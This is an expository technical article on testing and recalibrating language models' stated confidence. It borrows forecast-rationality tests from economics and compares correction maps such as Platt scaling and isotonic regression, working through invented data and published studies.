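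Servajean and Servajean argue for using the ratio with language models because AUROC tends to be higher on easier tasks. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium three two-way tasks: judging whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each model judged 10,000 or 20,000 sentences per task. The ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90. Across models and tasks, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′. In one comparison, Mistral had a higher ratio but a lower AUROC on speech versus writing than DeepSeek had on positive versus negative. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) also uses meta-d′, but to compare confidence scales.

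Cacioli holds that the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is undefined for open-ended questions. Asking a model for the capital of Australia doesn't offer it two alternatives, so there is no d′ to divide by. A researcher can force the calculation by treating "right answer" and "wrong answer" as the two alternatives. But then d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of correctness against confidence, and their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. Departures from 1 mainly reflect whether confidence varies more among right answers or among wrong ones. In Cacioli's data, the forced ratio had a rank correlation of 0.95 with a direct measure of that difference in variability.

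An earlier experiment shows how misleading the forced ratio can be. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) ran the same Llama model on the same 3,000 trivia questions with its weights stored at two levels of numerical precision. The ratio for arts questions went from 0.61, the lowest of four subjects, to 1.54, the highest, but the ranking of the subjects by AUROC did not change.

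Meta-d′ is easier to defend for two-way tasks, where Cacioli's objection does not apply. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on data from people making two-way visual judgments. None clearly outperformed the ratio, and AUROC depended strongly on how easy the task was. Rahnev also warns that the ratio becomes unstable when d′ is low and advises aiming for values above 1. The erratic Llama results had values below 0.9.

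The reply is weaker for open-ended questions. Servajean and Servajean note that researchers can still calculate meta-d′ by relabelling answers as right or wrong, but concede that some of its assumptions may then fail. Rahnev also says that most of the 17 measures apply only to two-way tasks. A researcher could instead show the model a right and a wrong answer and ask it to choose. This would give a proper d′, but it would measure how well the model recognises answers rather than how well it produces them.

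The dispute matters less for recovery than for comparing models. The ratio measures how well a model uses its evidence, but correcting stated confidence requires knowing how much information the numbers contain, whatever the reason. Resolution, mutual information and AUROC measure this directly, and all three work for open-ended questions.

### A procedure

1. **Fix the conditions.** Use the prompt, the type of question and the confidence scale that the correction will later have to handle. *Screen Before You Interpret* also tested 20 models by asking them whether to keep or withdraw each answer. How well these decisions tracked correctness was unrelated to the AUROC of the same models' stated confidence on exam questions, with a rank correlation of −0.07.

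2. **Clean the data.** Remove refusals, unreadable replies and default values, and count how many there were. Check a sample of the marks by hand, with extra attention to long answers.

3. **Plan for enough errors.** The number of wrong answers usually limits the precision, since most models get most questions right. Cacioli simulated a weak signal that gave high confidence to 90% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones. The test detected it in 77% of simulations with 40 errors and in 99% with 150. A model with 95% accuracy needs about 3,000 questions to make 150 errors.

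4. **Calculate resolution, mutual information and AUROC.** Shuffle the marks about 2,000 times to correct the mutual information and test it against chance. For an interval around AUROC, draw new samples of the same size from the answers, with replacement, and recalculate it each time. The invented model's AUROC of 0.66 has a 95% interval of about 0.63 to 0.70. With a tenth as many answers it would be about 0.56 to 0.77.

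5. **Check the threshold, if there will be one.** Suppose a company sends every answer stated below 90% to a human. In the invented data, 65% of the wrong answers would escape review and 13% of the right ones would go to it. A threshold of 50% would catch nothing, because the model never states a number that low. Real models behave similarly. With a threshold of 50, the numbers from 24 of the 33 models in the atlas failed Cacioli's screen, mostly because nearly every answer was above it. With a threshold of 90 or 95, 28 or 29 passed.

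If the shuffling test finds nothing and the AUROC interval is narrow and close to 0.5, the stated numbers carry no information and fitting a correction is pointless. For example, the small model Gemma 3 1B stated exactly 100 for 96% of the atlas questions, and its AUROC interval ran from 0.487 to 0.508. The best available estimate of the chance that any one of its answers is correct is its overall accuracy. If the interval is wide, the test is inconclusive and needs data with more wrong answers. A signal can also be real but too weak to use. For Gemma 3 4B, the interval ran from 0.502 to 0.553, so recalibrated numbers would barely differ from one answer to the next.

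Stated numbers that carry no information under one prompt may still carry some under another. Cacioli reanalysed published data on 11 older models, 10 question sets and 17 ways of asking for confidence. With a threshold of 90, the share of model and question-set combinations that failed the screen ranged from 19% to 60%, depending on how the researchers had asked. Trying another wording is therefore worthwhile before turning to a different signal.

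## Testing stated confidence the way economists test forecasts

Economists have long asked whether the people who forecast growth and inflation make full use of what they know. They call a forecast rational if nobody could have predicted its error from information the forecaster had at the time. Suppose a bank's growth forecasts come out half a point too low year after year. Anyone who notices the pattern can add half a point and do better than the bank. Users can recover information from a language model's stated confidence in the same way. If its answers at 95% confidence are right 80% of the time, a user who knows this can read 95% as 80%.

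### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

The standard test fits a straight line through pairs of forecasts and outcomes:

outcome = α + β × forecast + error

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, fit the line outcome = α + β × forecast. They call a forecast unbiased if its average equals the average outcome, and efficient if β is 1, which means that the errors are unrelated to the size of the forecast. They test whether the data are consistent with both α = 0 and β = 1, given the sampling error. They also point out that the corrected forecast, α + β × forecast, will be more accurate than the original as long as the economy and the forecaster's methods stay much the same.

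They ran this test on business forecasts of the American economy, mostly for 1953 to 1963. The forecasts usually failed, mainly because forecasters had underestimated consumption and national output. Every slope was below 1. The lowest was 0.61, for spending on plant and equipment, which means those forecasts were too far from their average and should have been about 40% closer to it.

The joint test is stricter than a test for bias. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on average, and its accuracy at each stated value is 20% plus 0.75 times that value. Its average accuracy is then 80%, so it has no overall bias. But it is right only 95% of the time when it states 100%, and 65% of the time when it states 60%. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) credits Holden and Peel with the general point that α = 0 and β = 1 are sufficient but not necessary for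 a forecast to be unbiased. Someone who relies on individual confidence values needs the stricter condition.

With right answers coded 1 and wrong ones 0, the invented data give α = −0.73 and β = 1.58. The slope β is more than three standard errors from 1, and the average error of 21 percentage points is about 15 standard errors from zero, so the test rejects decisively. A yes-or-no outcome varies more when its probability is near 50%, and the standard errors have to allow for this.

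Mincer and Zarnowitz also split the mean squared error, which for stated confidence is the Brier score, into three parts. In the invented data, the Brier score is 0.244, of which overall bias accounts for 0.0441 and the wrong slope for 0.0024. A straight-line correction would remove both and leave the third part, 0.1977. Perfect recalibration would leave 0.1963, so the straight line removes nearly all the error that any correction of the stated confidences could remove.

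### The same test in log-odds

A straight line in probabilities can give impossible results. For a stated confidence of 45%, the fitted line predicts an accuracy slightly below zero. The logistic version of the test avoids this:

log-odds(probability of being right) = α + β × log-odds(stated confidence)

Software finds the α and β that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) calls them the Cox intercept and slope. An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 again mean good calibration. With a slope of 1, a negative intercept means overconfidence, although the review states the opposite.

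For the invented data, α = −1.27 and β = 0.89. These values are close to what we get by solving the earlier equation for distorted confidence, log-odds(s) = a + b × log-odds(p), for log-odds(p). With the earlier values a = 1.4 and b = 1.1, the solution has α = −1.4/1.1 ≈ −1.27 and β = 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91.

| Stated confidence | Share right | Fitted line in probabilities | Fitted line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
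| 95% | 80% | 77% | 79% |
| 90% | 65% | 69% | 67% |
| 80% | 50% | 53% | 49% |
| 60% | 30% | 22% | 29% |

The two slopes differ because the relationship between stated confidence and accuracy is curved in probabilities and nearly straight in log-odds. The slope of 1.58, in probabilities, suggests that the model varies its confidence too little, while the slope of 0.89, in log-odds, suggests that it does so slightly too much. Between 95% and 90% stated confidence, accuracy falls by three points for each point of confidence. It falls by 1.5 points between 90% and 80%, and by one between 80% and 60%. The slope of 1.58 averages these rates, so it would change if the model used its four confidence levels in different proportions. In log-odds, the slopes between neighbouring confidence levels are 1.03, 0.76 and 0.86.

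The curve arises because probabilities bunch together near 100%. Going from 90% to 95% takes about the same step in log-odds as going from 65% to 80%. A model that shifts every belief upward by a fixed amount in log-odds therefore turns large differences in accuracy into small differences in stated confidence, which makes the slope steep in probabilities. The log-odds slope of 0.89 has a standard error of about 0.10, so the invented data are consistent with a pure shift, which would give a slope of exactly 1.

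The logistic test uses the same equation as Platt scaling, one of the most common recalibration maps. A researcher can test a model's stated confidence by checking whether α differs from 0 or β from 1, and can correct it by putting it into the fitted equation to get a new probability. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) uses Platt scaling to correct predicted risks of death. *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (2026) extends both the test and the correction to outcomes with more than two categories.

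Refitting the intercept with the slope fixed at 1 isolates the shift in level. In the invented data, this gives an intercept of −1.52. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) uses the same method on predictions about 1,412 patients.

Few researchers have run these regressions on stated confidence. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, though they do not use the economists' name for the test. They generated 10,000 reasoning questions from facts in an online database and regressed correctness on stated confidence for five older models. The slope was 2.77 for OpenAI's o1, 2.57 for GPT-4o, 1.46 for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.36 for GPT-3.5 and 0.67 for Llama 3.2 3B. Stated confidence explained at most 8% of the variation in correctness for any model. For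 people answering some of the same questions, the slope was about 0.5.

Sun and colleagues interpret the steep slopes as a strong Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know least to overrate themselves most, because the models' overconfidence grows as their stated confidence falls. But whether it grows depends on the scale used to measure it. According to the fitted line for GPT-4o, answers at 95%, 90% and 85% confidence are right about 67%, 54% and 41% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 28 to 44 percentage points, but in log-odds it stays between 2.0 and 2.2. A constant upward shift in log-odds is therefore enough to explain the pattern, without assuming that the model is worse at judging its own accuracy on the hardest questions.

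### Errors that other information predicts

A forecaster usually has more information than the number it reports, and a rational forecast takes all of that information into account. The general efficiency test regresses the forecast error on any information that was available at the time. For a language model, this could include the topic, the language of the question or the length of the answer. If any of these predicts the error, the model did not make full use of it when stating its confidence.

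Suppose that half of the invented model's 500 answers at 95% are about history and half are about law, and that 225 of the history answers and 175 of the law answers are right. Recalibrating on stated confidence alone gives 80% for all of them. Adding the topic gives 90% for history and 70% for law, which lowers the best achievable Brier score from 0.1963 to 0.1913 and increases resolution by about a quarter.

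Adding the topic to the logistic regression alongside stated confidence is better than comparing raw errors between topics. In the invented data, the error rises from 15 to 30 percentage points as stated confidence falls, so a topic on which the model states lower confidence would show larger errors even if the topic itself made no difference.

Difficulty needs more care because researchers often measure it by how many other models fail a question, which the tested model cannot know. If this measure predicts the errors, the model was not necessarily irrational, but a user who has the measure can still use it to improve the estimates. Difficulty can also be confused with other variables, such as language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares models' calibration in African languages with their calibration on especially hard English questions, so that a gap between languages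 does not just reflect harder questions.

Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019) point out in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* that passing an efficiency test is necessary but not sufficient for rationality, and that the result can depend on which variables the researcher chose. Testing many variables risks false positives, since about one in 20 irrelevant variables will appear to predict the errors at the usual 5% level. Any pattern therefore needs checking on new questions.

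### Tests on revisions

When forecasters update a forecast, the changes should also be unpredictable. A rational forecaster who knew that tomorrow's forecast would probably be higher would raise the forecast today. In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus turned this into a test that does not require knowing the outcome. It checks whether successive revisions of a forecast of the same event are uncorrelated, as they should be.

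In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) also use the outcome, regressing the forecast error (outcome minus forecast) on the latest forecast revision. A positive coefficient means that forecasters moved in the right direction but not far enough, and a negative one means they overreacted. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found widespread evidence in American and international surveys that information reaches forecasters slowly or imperfectly. Predictable errors in a survey can therefore reflect limited information, even if the forecasters reason well.

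A language model's weights do not change during a conversation, so its forecast changes only when its input text changes or when it samples a different reply. A revision is the difference between the probabilities the model states before and after someone adds new evidence to the prompt. A researcher can also copy a conversation at one point and continue each copy with different evidence, which is impossible with people.

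*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses such copies to separate what a model predicts from how much evidence the prediction is worth. Two ideal observers might both put the chance of an event at 50%, one after 4 observations and the other after 48. If both then see 16 more, and the event occurs in 12 of them, the first should move to 70% and the second only to 56%. When the experimenters gave models the same 16 new observations, how far a prediction moved depended less on the amount of earlier evidence than on its form and the question used to elicit the prediction. A stated confidence of 50% therefore doesn't show how a model will respond to new evidence.

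In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested whether models revise their beliefs predictably as they reason. A rational belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value equals its present value. The researchers regressed each change in belief on the belief before it, for six models answering forecasting questions, debating contested opinions and judging paper submissions. With step-by-step reasoning, the coefficient was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions, so models that started out favouring a claim tended to favour it more as they reasoned. On forecasting questions the average coefficient was 0.037, so a starting belief 10 points higher was followed by a change about 0.4 points higher at each reasoning step. Larger departures from zero were associated with worse Brier scores on these questions.

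A second model read each reasoning step and rated the belief it expressed, so these were not stated confidences. Random errors in the ratings would have pushed the coefficient below zero, so they cannot explain the result. But the raters may have given more extreme scores to longer arguments, which would push the coefficient above zero. The study also covered only the model's own reasoning, without adding outside evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale condition to a model's successive answers to the same question, also without new outside evidence.

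A rational forecaster can fail these tests if its report function is distorted. Suppose a model believes an answer is 50% likely to be right, and the next piece of evidence is equally likely to move that belief to 80% or to 20%. The belief is a martingale because the average of 80% and 20% is 50%. If the model adds 1.5 to the log-odds of everything it reports, it will first state 82% and then either 95% or 53%. The average of those is 74%, so its stated confidence predictably falls by 8 points on average. Revision tests should therefore use recalibrated numbers, because otherwise a failure may reflect only the distortion that the calibration test already found.

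### When a biased forecast is rational

All these tests assume that the forecaster wants to minimise squared errors. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, point out that a forecaster should lean away from whichever kind of error does more harm. For example, a firm that loses customers whenever its stock runs out will sensibly forecast high sales. In a survey of professional forecasters of American output growth, 90 of 108 underestimated growth on average. The standard test rejected rationality for close to 30% of them at the 5% level. When Elliott and colleagues allowed overestimates and underestimates to do unequal harm, the rejection rate fell to about 5%, as expected if all the forecasters were rational. Overestimates had to be only modestly more harmful to produce this result. But they warn that their test has little power with so few forecasts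 per person, so it may miss real irrationality. The standard test can also miss irrationality if a forecaster's mistake cancels the effect of unequal harm.

Their argument has a simple form for stated confidence. Let p be the forecaster's belief that an answer is right and s the confidence it states. Suppose that falling short of certainty on a right answer costs w1 × (1 − s)², and that any confidence in a wrong answer costs w0 × s². The expected cost is

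w1 × p × (1 − s)² + w0 × (1 − p) × s²

If w1 and w0 are equal, this is the expected Brier score multiplied by a constant, and stating s = p costs least. In general, setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

w1 × p × (1 − s) = w0 × (1 − p) × s

Dividing both sides by w0 × (1 − p) × (1 − s) gives s/(1 − s) = (w1/w0) × p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms gives

log-odds(s) = log-odds(p) + ln(w1/w0)

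Unequal penalties therefore shift every report by the same amount in log-odds, with a slope of exactly 1. The invented data show this pattern, with a shift of 1.52. If unequal penalties caused it, the ratio w1/w0 would be about 4.6, and the model would be reporting as if doubting a right answer were penalized 4.6 times as heavily as trusting a wrong one. With this ratio, a forecaster should state 82% for a belief of 50%, and 95% for a belief of 80%.

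A forecaster may also look irrational because it is answering a different question from the one the test assumes. Dimitriadis and colleagues analysed nearly 4,000 answers to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey about future earnings. The researchers could reject rationality if people were reporting the average or median of what they expected, but not if they were reporting the single most likely value. When a model judges whether its own answer is right or wrong, the most likely outcome is "right" whenever it believes the chance of being right is above 50%. A model that interpreted a request for confidence this way would state 100% for all such answers, even one it thought only 51% likely to be right.

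### What outcomes cannot settle

The cost ratio of 4.6 is only one explanation of the invented data, because outcomes alone don't show whether the model distorts its reports or has distorted beliefs. The model might honestly report inflated beliefs. Or it might overestimate its chances by 0.76 in log-odds and add another 0.76 when it reports them, which would imply a cost ratio of only about 2.1.

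Even with calibrated beliefs, the inferred loss asymmetry depends on the assumed form of the loss function. Monostoriné Grolmusz, working with Lieli and Stinchcombe, showed in *Essays on Economic Forecasting Under General Loss Functions* (2023) that very different loss functions, even ones with opposite asymmetries, can fit the same forecasts equally well. Elliott and colleagues had avoided this problem by assuming that the loss depends only on the size and direction of the error. If it can also depend on the level of the forecast or the outcome, the asymmetry is no longer identifiable from the data.

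Some set of incentives can make any strictly increasing distortion of stated confidence rational, so the shape of a distortion doesn't prove a model's motives. For example, a forecaster with belief p might report f(p), where f always gives a higher number for a higher belief. If the forecaster is scored by converting the stated number back into the belief behind it and applying the Brier score to that belief, the best strategy is to state f(p), however distorted f may be.

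Recalibration doesn't depend on which explanation is correct, since answers given at 95% confidence are right 80% of the time under all of them. But the explanation matters if the correction has to work when conditions change. Describing the consequences of errors differently in the prompt might make a model's reports more accurate if it inflates them in response to incentives, but might not if its beliefs are inflated. The difference also matters to anyone who lets the model act, since a model that only exaggerates in its reports may still make sound decisions.

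Distinguishing the explanations requires evidence from behaviour. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o was less likely to decline a question if it had earlier shown high confidence in its answer. Once the regression included confidence, a measure of the question's difficulty added no significant predictive power. This suggests that the confidence reflects something the model acts on. But these results don't establish the absolute level of the model's beliefs, because a model could show the same relationship even if all its beliefs were too high.

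### Language models as economic forecasters

Economists have applied rationality tests more often to language models' forecasts of economic quantities than to the models' confidence in their answers. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave GPT-4o the last 12 weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank them for the following week, in 1,283 contests. The model gave the most weight to recent returns and ranked recent winners highly, but returns in the data tended to reverse, so the stocks it ranked highly tended to do worse. Its errors were predictable from numbers in the prompt, which is what an efficiency test is designed to detect. The best of several rewordings of the prompt reduced the excess weight on recent returns by only about 30%.

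Chen and colleagues also asked for a forecast of the next month's return, with a low and a high value meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time. Across 500 random cases, the average forecast was 2.0%, but the average return was 1.12%. The ranges contained the outcome about 69% of the time. Ranges set at the 10th and 90th percentiles of the past returns in the prompt would have contained it 78% of the time. In the ranking task, GPT-4o also stated its confidence in each ranking. In a February 2025 version of the study, Chen and colleagues reported that this confidence averaged 0.73 and that taking it into account did not make the forecasts more accurate.

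Evidence from artificial data is more mixed. Several experiments use series in which each value equals the previous one multiplied by a persistence factor, plus random noise. If the factor is 0, past values don't help predict the next one, and if it is 1, the best forecast is the latest value. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) reports that the one-step forecasts of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied a persistence close to the true one, but their longer-term forecasts showed biases like those of human participants.

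Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, found overreaction in Qwen3-32B's forecasts. When they regressed its forecast errors on its revisions, the coefficient ranged from −0.46 at a persistence of 0 to −0.26 at a persistence of 1. At a persistence of 0, when the model raised a forecast by one unit, the outcome tended to fall about half a unit short of the new forecast.

These results may be compatible. Random noise in a model's forecasts would not change the average persistence they imply, but it would push the revision coefficient below zero. At a persistence of 0, adding independent noise of equal size to each forecast would produce a coefficient of −0.5 even if the model ignored recent trends, so in that case the coefficient cannot distinguish overreaction from noise. The same caution applies to stated confidence, because a model can give different numbers when asked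 the same question twice.

Gao and colleagues then trained Qwen to forecast rationally by fine-tuning it on about 30,000 examples in which the target was the best possible forecast. On new series, the revision coefficients shrank to between −0.07 and −0.03, none distinguishable from zero. For actual stocks, where nobody knows the best forecast, they trained the model on the returns that followed, using data from 2001 to 2011. Before training, each extra percentage point of return in the latest month raised the model's forecast by 0.39 points. After training, it lowered the forecast by 0.12 points on data from 2016 to 2024, in line with the tendency of returns to reverse. Unlike a recalibration map, which only corrects the model's output, this training changes the forecast itself. But the method requires access to the model's weights, and the experiment covered only one model and closely related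 forecasting tasks.

### When the model already knows the outcome

Researchers usually test forecasting methods on past events, because they can compare the forecasts with the outcomes immediately. This test is unreliable for language models, since their training data may describe what happened. For example, a model trained in 2024 and asked to forecast events in 2015 may reproduce the outcomes from its training data instead of predicting them.

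*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) tests whether a model's forecasts are more accurate when the model is more likely to have absorbed the outcome from its training data. It estimates this likelihood with a separate query that gives little more than a company and a date. Forecasts were more accurate where the likelihood was higher in two tasks, predicting stock returns from headlines and predicting investment from company earnings calls. For dates after the end of the training data, the estimated likelihood fell almost to zero and its link with accuracy was no longer significant.

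Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not reliably help. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) asked models to forecast American interest rates from a few economic statistics and told them to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. One prompt gave the statistics with their real date, May 2005, and another gave the same statistics with a date in 2030. A model that followed the instruction should give the same range of forecasts for both dates, but none of the tested models did. This failure casts serious doubt on their apparent past accuracy, though passing would not have proved that they were free of contamination.

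The effect can be large. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) collected ChatGPT's forecasts of American inflation in real time. These were mostly inaccurate and out of date, although ChatGPT's simulated forecasts of past inflation had been about as good as those from standard methods.

Contamination also makes any correction fitted on past events unreliable. Suppose the invented model's questions were forecasts, and it correctly remembered the outcome for 250 of its 500 answers at 95%. Since it got 400 right in total, it got only 150 of the other 250 right. The fitted correction would turn 95% into 80%, but the true figure for events that have not happened yet would be 60%. With ordinary factual questions, the user wants the model to remember. Even so, a published test may have appeared in the training data along with its answers, and a correction fitted on it would then leave the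 model's confidence too high on new questions. The safest labelled questions for forecasting are about events after the model's release, but these accumulate slowly for economic series published monthly or quarterly.

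## Fitting a correction to stated confidence

A recalibration map converts stated confidence into the probability of being right. To fit one, a researcher chooses a family of curves and uses labelled questions to find the curve that best predicts which answers are right. A more flexible family can follow more kinds of distortion, but it needs more questions and can fit chance patterns in the data.

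### The four main maps

In this table, s is the stated confidence and L is its log-odds.

| Map | Log-odds of the corrected confidence | Fitted numbers | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | L / T | 1 | Distance from 50% |
| Platt scaling | α + β × L | 2 | Distance from 50% and overall level |
| Beta calibration | c + a × ln(s) − b × ln(1 − s) | 3 | Overall level, and the stretch below and above 50% separately |
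| Isotonic regression | Any steps that never go down | Up to one per stated value | Any shape that keeps the order |

Temperature scaling moves every stated confidence towards 50% when T is above 1 and away from 50% when T is below 1. A stated 50% doesn't change, and no number can move from one side of 50% to the other. This T is separate from the temperature setting used when a model generates text.

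Platt scaling adds a shift, which makes it the same equation as the logistic rationality test. Some papers, including *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) and *Pinocchio* (2026), use the name for a version that puts s itself into the equation instead of its log-odds. On the invented data, that version turns 95, 90, 80 and 60 into about 77, 70, 53 and 22, a worse fit than the log-odds version. It also has no setting that leaves all the numbers unchanged, so it will slightly distort the stated confidence of a model that was already calibrated.

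Beta calibration fits a separate slope to each half of the confidence scale. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) shows that in log-odds its curve is roughly two straight pieces that always meet at 50%, with slope a below and b above. If a equals b, beta calibration becomes Platt scaling, and if the intercept c is also zero, it becomes temperature scaling, as *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) points out. Language models seldom state less than 50% confidence in their own answers, so there is often little data for fitting the lower piece. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, recommends a map without a fixed formula when the distortion is severe and has a complicated shape.

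Isotonic regression fits such a map. It assumes only that answers with higher stated confidence are right at least as often as answers with lower stated confidence. The usual algorithm starts with the share of right answers at each stated value. Wherever a higher value has a lower share than the value below it, the algorithm pools the two groups and gives both the combined share. It repeats this until the shares never fall as stated confidence rises. Suppose a small sample has 5 answers at 60%, of which 3 are right, and 15 at 80%, of which 7 are right. The shares are 60% and 47%, so the higher value has the lower share. The algorithm pools the groups and gives both values a share of 10 out of 20, or 50%.

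### Correcting the invented data

Software usually fits these maps by minimizing log loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the map gave to what happened. For the invented data, this gives T = 2.6 for temperature scaling, and α = −1.27 and β = 0.89 for Platt scaling, the same values as in the logistic test.

| Stated confidence | Share right | Temperature | Platt | Beta | Isotonic |
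|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 76% | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 65% | 70% | 67% | 66% | 65% |
| 80% | 50% | 63% | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| 60% | 30% | 54% | 29% | 31% | 30% |

Temperature scaling fits poorly at the bottom of the table. Only 30% of the answers given with 60% confidence were right, but it lowers that confidence only to 54% because it cannot move a value from above 50% to below it. It still reduces the Brier score from 0.244 to 0.203 and the ECE from 0.21 to 0.07, because most answers are in the top two rows. Platt scaling reduces the Brier score to 0.196, almost exactly the 0.1963 that perfect recalibration would achieve, and the ECE to 0.01. The third parameter of beta calibration improves the Brier score by less than 0.0001.

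### Reports of 0 and 100

The log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite, so any map that uses log-odds needs those reports moved inwards to some limit first. The choice of limit can change the corrected confidence substantially. Suppose the invented model stated 100% on a new question. The fitted Platt line would return 94% if the researcher had replaced 100% with 99%, and 99% if the replacement was 99.9%. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) uses a limit of one in a million for its log-odds calculations. That limit would replace 100% with 99.9999%, and the line would return 99.998%. A limit of 99% also removes any difference between reports of 99% and 100%.

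If a model often states 100, it is safer to treat 100 as a separate category and estimate the success rate of those answers directly, because the researcher then doesn't have to decide how far 100 lies from 99. If the model rarely states 100, the researcher can try several limits and keep the one that predicts best on questions left out of the fit.

The corrected numbers can also reach 0% or 100%. If a model stated 40% three times and was wrong each time, isotonic regression would return 0% for every later answer at 40%. *Beyond ECE* (2026) measured the effect on ordinary classifiers across 15 data sets. It rated their confidence scores as risky on 6 data sets before correction, 11 after isotonic regression and 3 after Platt scaling. *Pinocchio* keeps isotonic outputs between 1% and 99%. Another remedy adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to the end group, which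 would turn 0 out of 3 into 1 out of 5, or 20%.

Platt's original method includes a similar precaution. It replaces the outcomes 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme targets, as *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2012) describes. With N₁ right answers and N₀ wrong ones, the targets are (N₁ + 1)/(N₁ + 2) and 1/(N₀ + 2). For the invented data they are 0.9985 and 0.0032, which are very close to 1 and 0, so the change matters only in small samples.

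### How many labelled questions each map needs

A more flexible correction has more numbers to fit, and the error in estimating each one raises the expected Brier score on new questions. If a researcher estimates a group's success rate p from m answers, the estimate has an average squared error of p(1 − p)/m. The group makes up m/n of all n answers, so this error adds p(1 − p)/n to the expected Brier score. For a model like the invented one, that is about 0.2/n for each fitted number, and the same approximation works for the parameters of a Platt line.

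With 1,000 labelled questions, estimating Platt scaling's two parameters adds about 0.0004 to the error, and estimating a separate rate for each of the four stated values adds about 0.0008. With 100 questions, these figures rise to 0.004 and 0.008. Recalibration can reduce the error by 0.048, so even 100 questions would capture most of the benefit. Separate rates remove the last 0.0001 of error that a straight line leaves, but this would outweigh their extra estimation error only beyond roughly 4,000 questions. A model that used 20 different values would need more questions.

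Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana varied the number of labelled cases from 32 to 8,192 on eight classification problems. Both Platt scaling and isotonic regression improved the probabilities from boosted decision trees, an older kind of classifier, even with very few cases. Platt scaling was better below about 2,000 cases because isotonic regression overfitted. Tiwari and colleagues tested both corrections on nearly 5,000 forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models and found almost the same Brier score, 0.0757 for Platt scaling and 0.0756 for isotonic regression.

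Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, report that isotonic regression was often effective with as few as 50 examples. This is consistent with the figure of 2,000 because they tested whether a correction reduces the error at all, which is easy when the raw error is large, while Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared corrections to find the best one. Ma and colleagues also used token probabilities on mathematics questions, and the number of examples they needed varied with question difficulty.

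For stated confidence itself, the evidence slightly favours Platt scaling in small samples. Zhao and colleagues compared the maps on four combinations of model and question set, and Platt scaling had a lower ECE than isotonic regression in all four. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, the ECE was 0.026 with Platt scaling and 0.078 with isotonic regression. Histogram binning, which gives each range of confidence its own success rate without requiring the rates to rise, increased the ECE there from 0.176 to 0.232. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also found Platt scaling the most consistent, for confidence expressed in ordinary language. But in Shen's tests of small models, with 200 labelled questions per map, isotonic regression had the lower ECE in 12 of 22 comparisons and Platt scaling in 7.

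### Testing the correction on held-out questions

The Brier scores for the invented data are slightly better than they would be on new questions, because the maps were fitted and tested on the same answers. If the shares in the table were the true rates, the fitted Platt map would score about 0.1968 on new questions and the isotonic map about 0.1971. The gap between scores on old and new questions grows with the number of parameters, so the most flexible map will nearly always score best when tested on the fitting data.

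The simplest safeguard is to fit the map on half the questions and score it on the other half. Cross-fitting uses the data more fully by fitting one map on each half, applying it to the other half and scoring all the answers together. No answer is then corrected by a map that was fitted to it.

Everything derived from one question, including paraphrases and repeated attempts, must stay on the same side of the split. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) corrected each forecast using a map fitted on all the others. Murphy notes that the others could include forecasts of the same question made on different dates, which may have made the results look too good. For forecasts of events, the split should also be chronological. Tiwari and colleagues fit each correction only on questions whose outcomes were known when the new forecast was made, and apply no correction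 until they have 150 eligible past forecasts.

The researcher can refit a Platt line to the corrected numbers on the held-out answers. An intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 mean that the correction works on those answers too, while a slope well below 1 usually means overfitting. The uncorrected numbers are also worth comparing, because a correction can harm a model that didn't need one. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that isotonic regression lowered the ECE of stated confidence in 19 of 21 cases, which covered three models on seven question sets. In the other two, the ECE rose from only 0.014 and 0.005.

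### Why the ranking does not change

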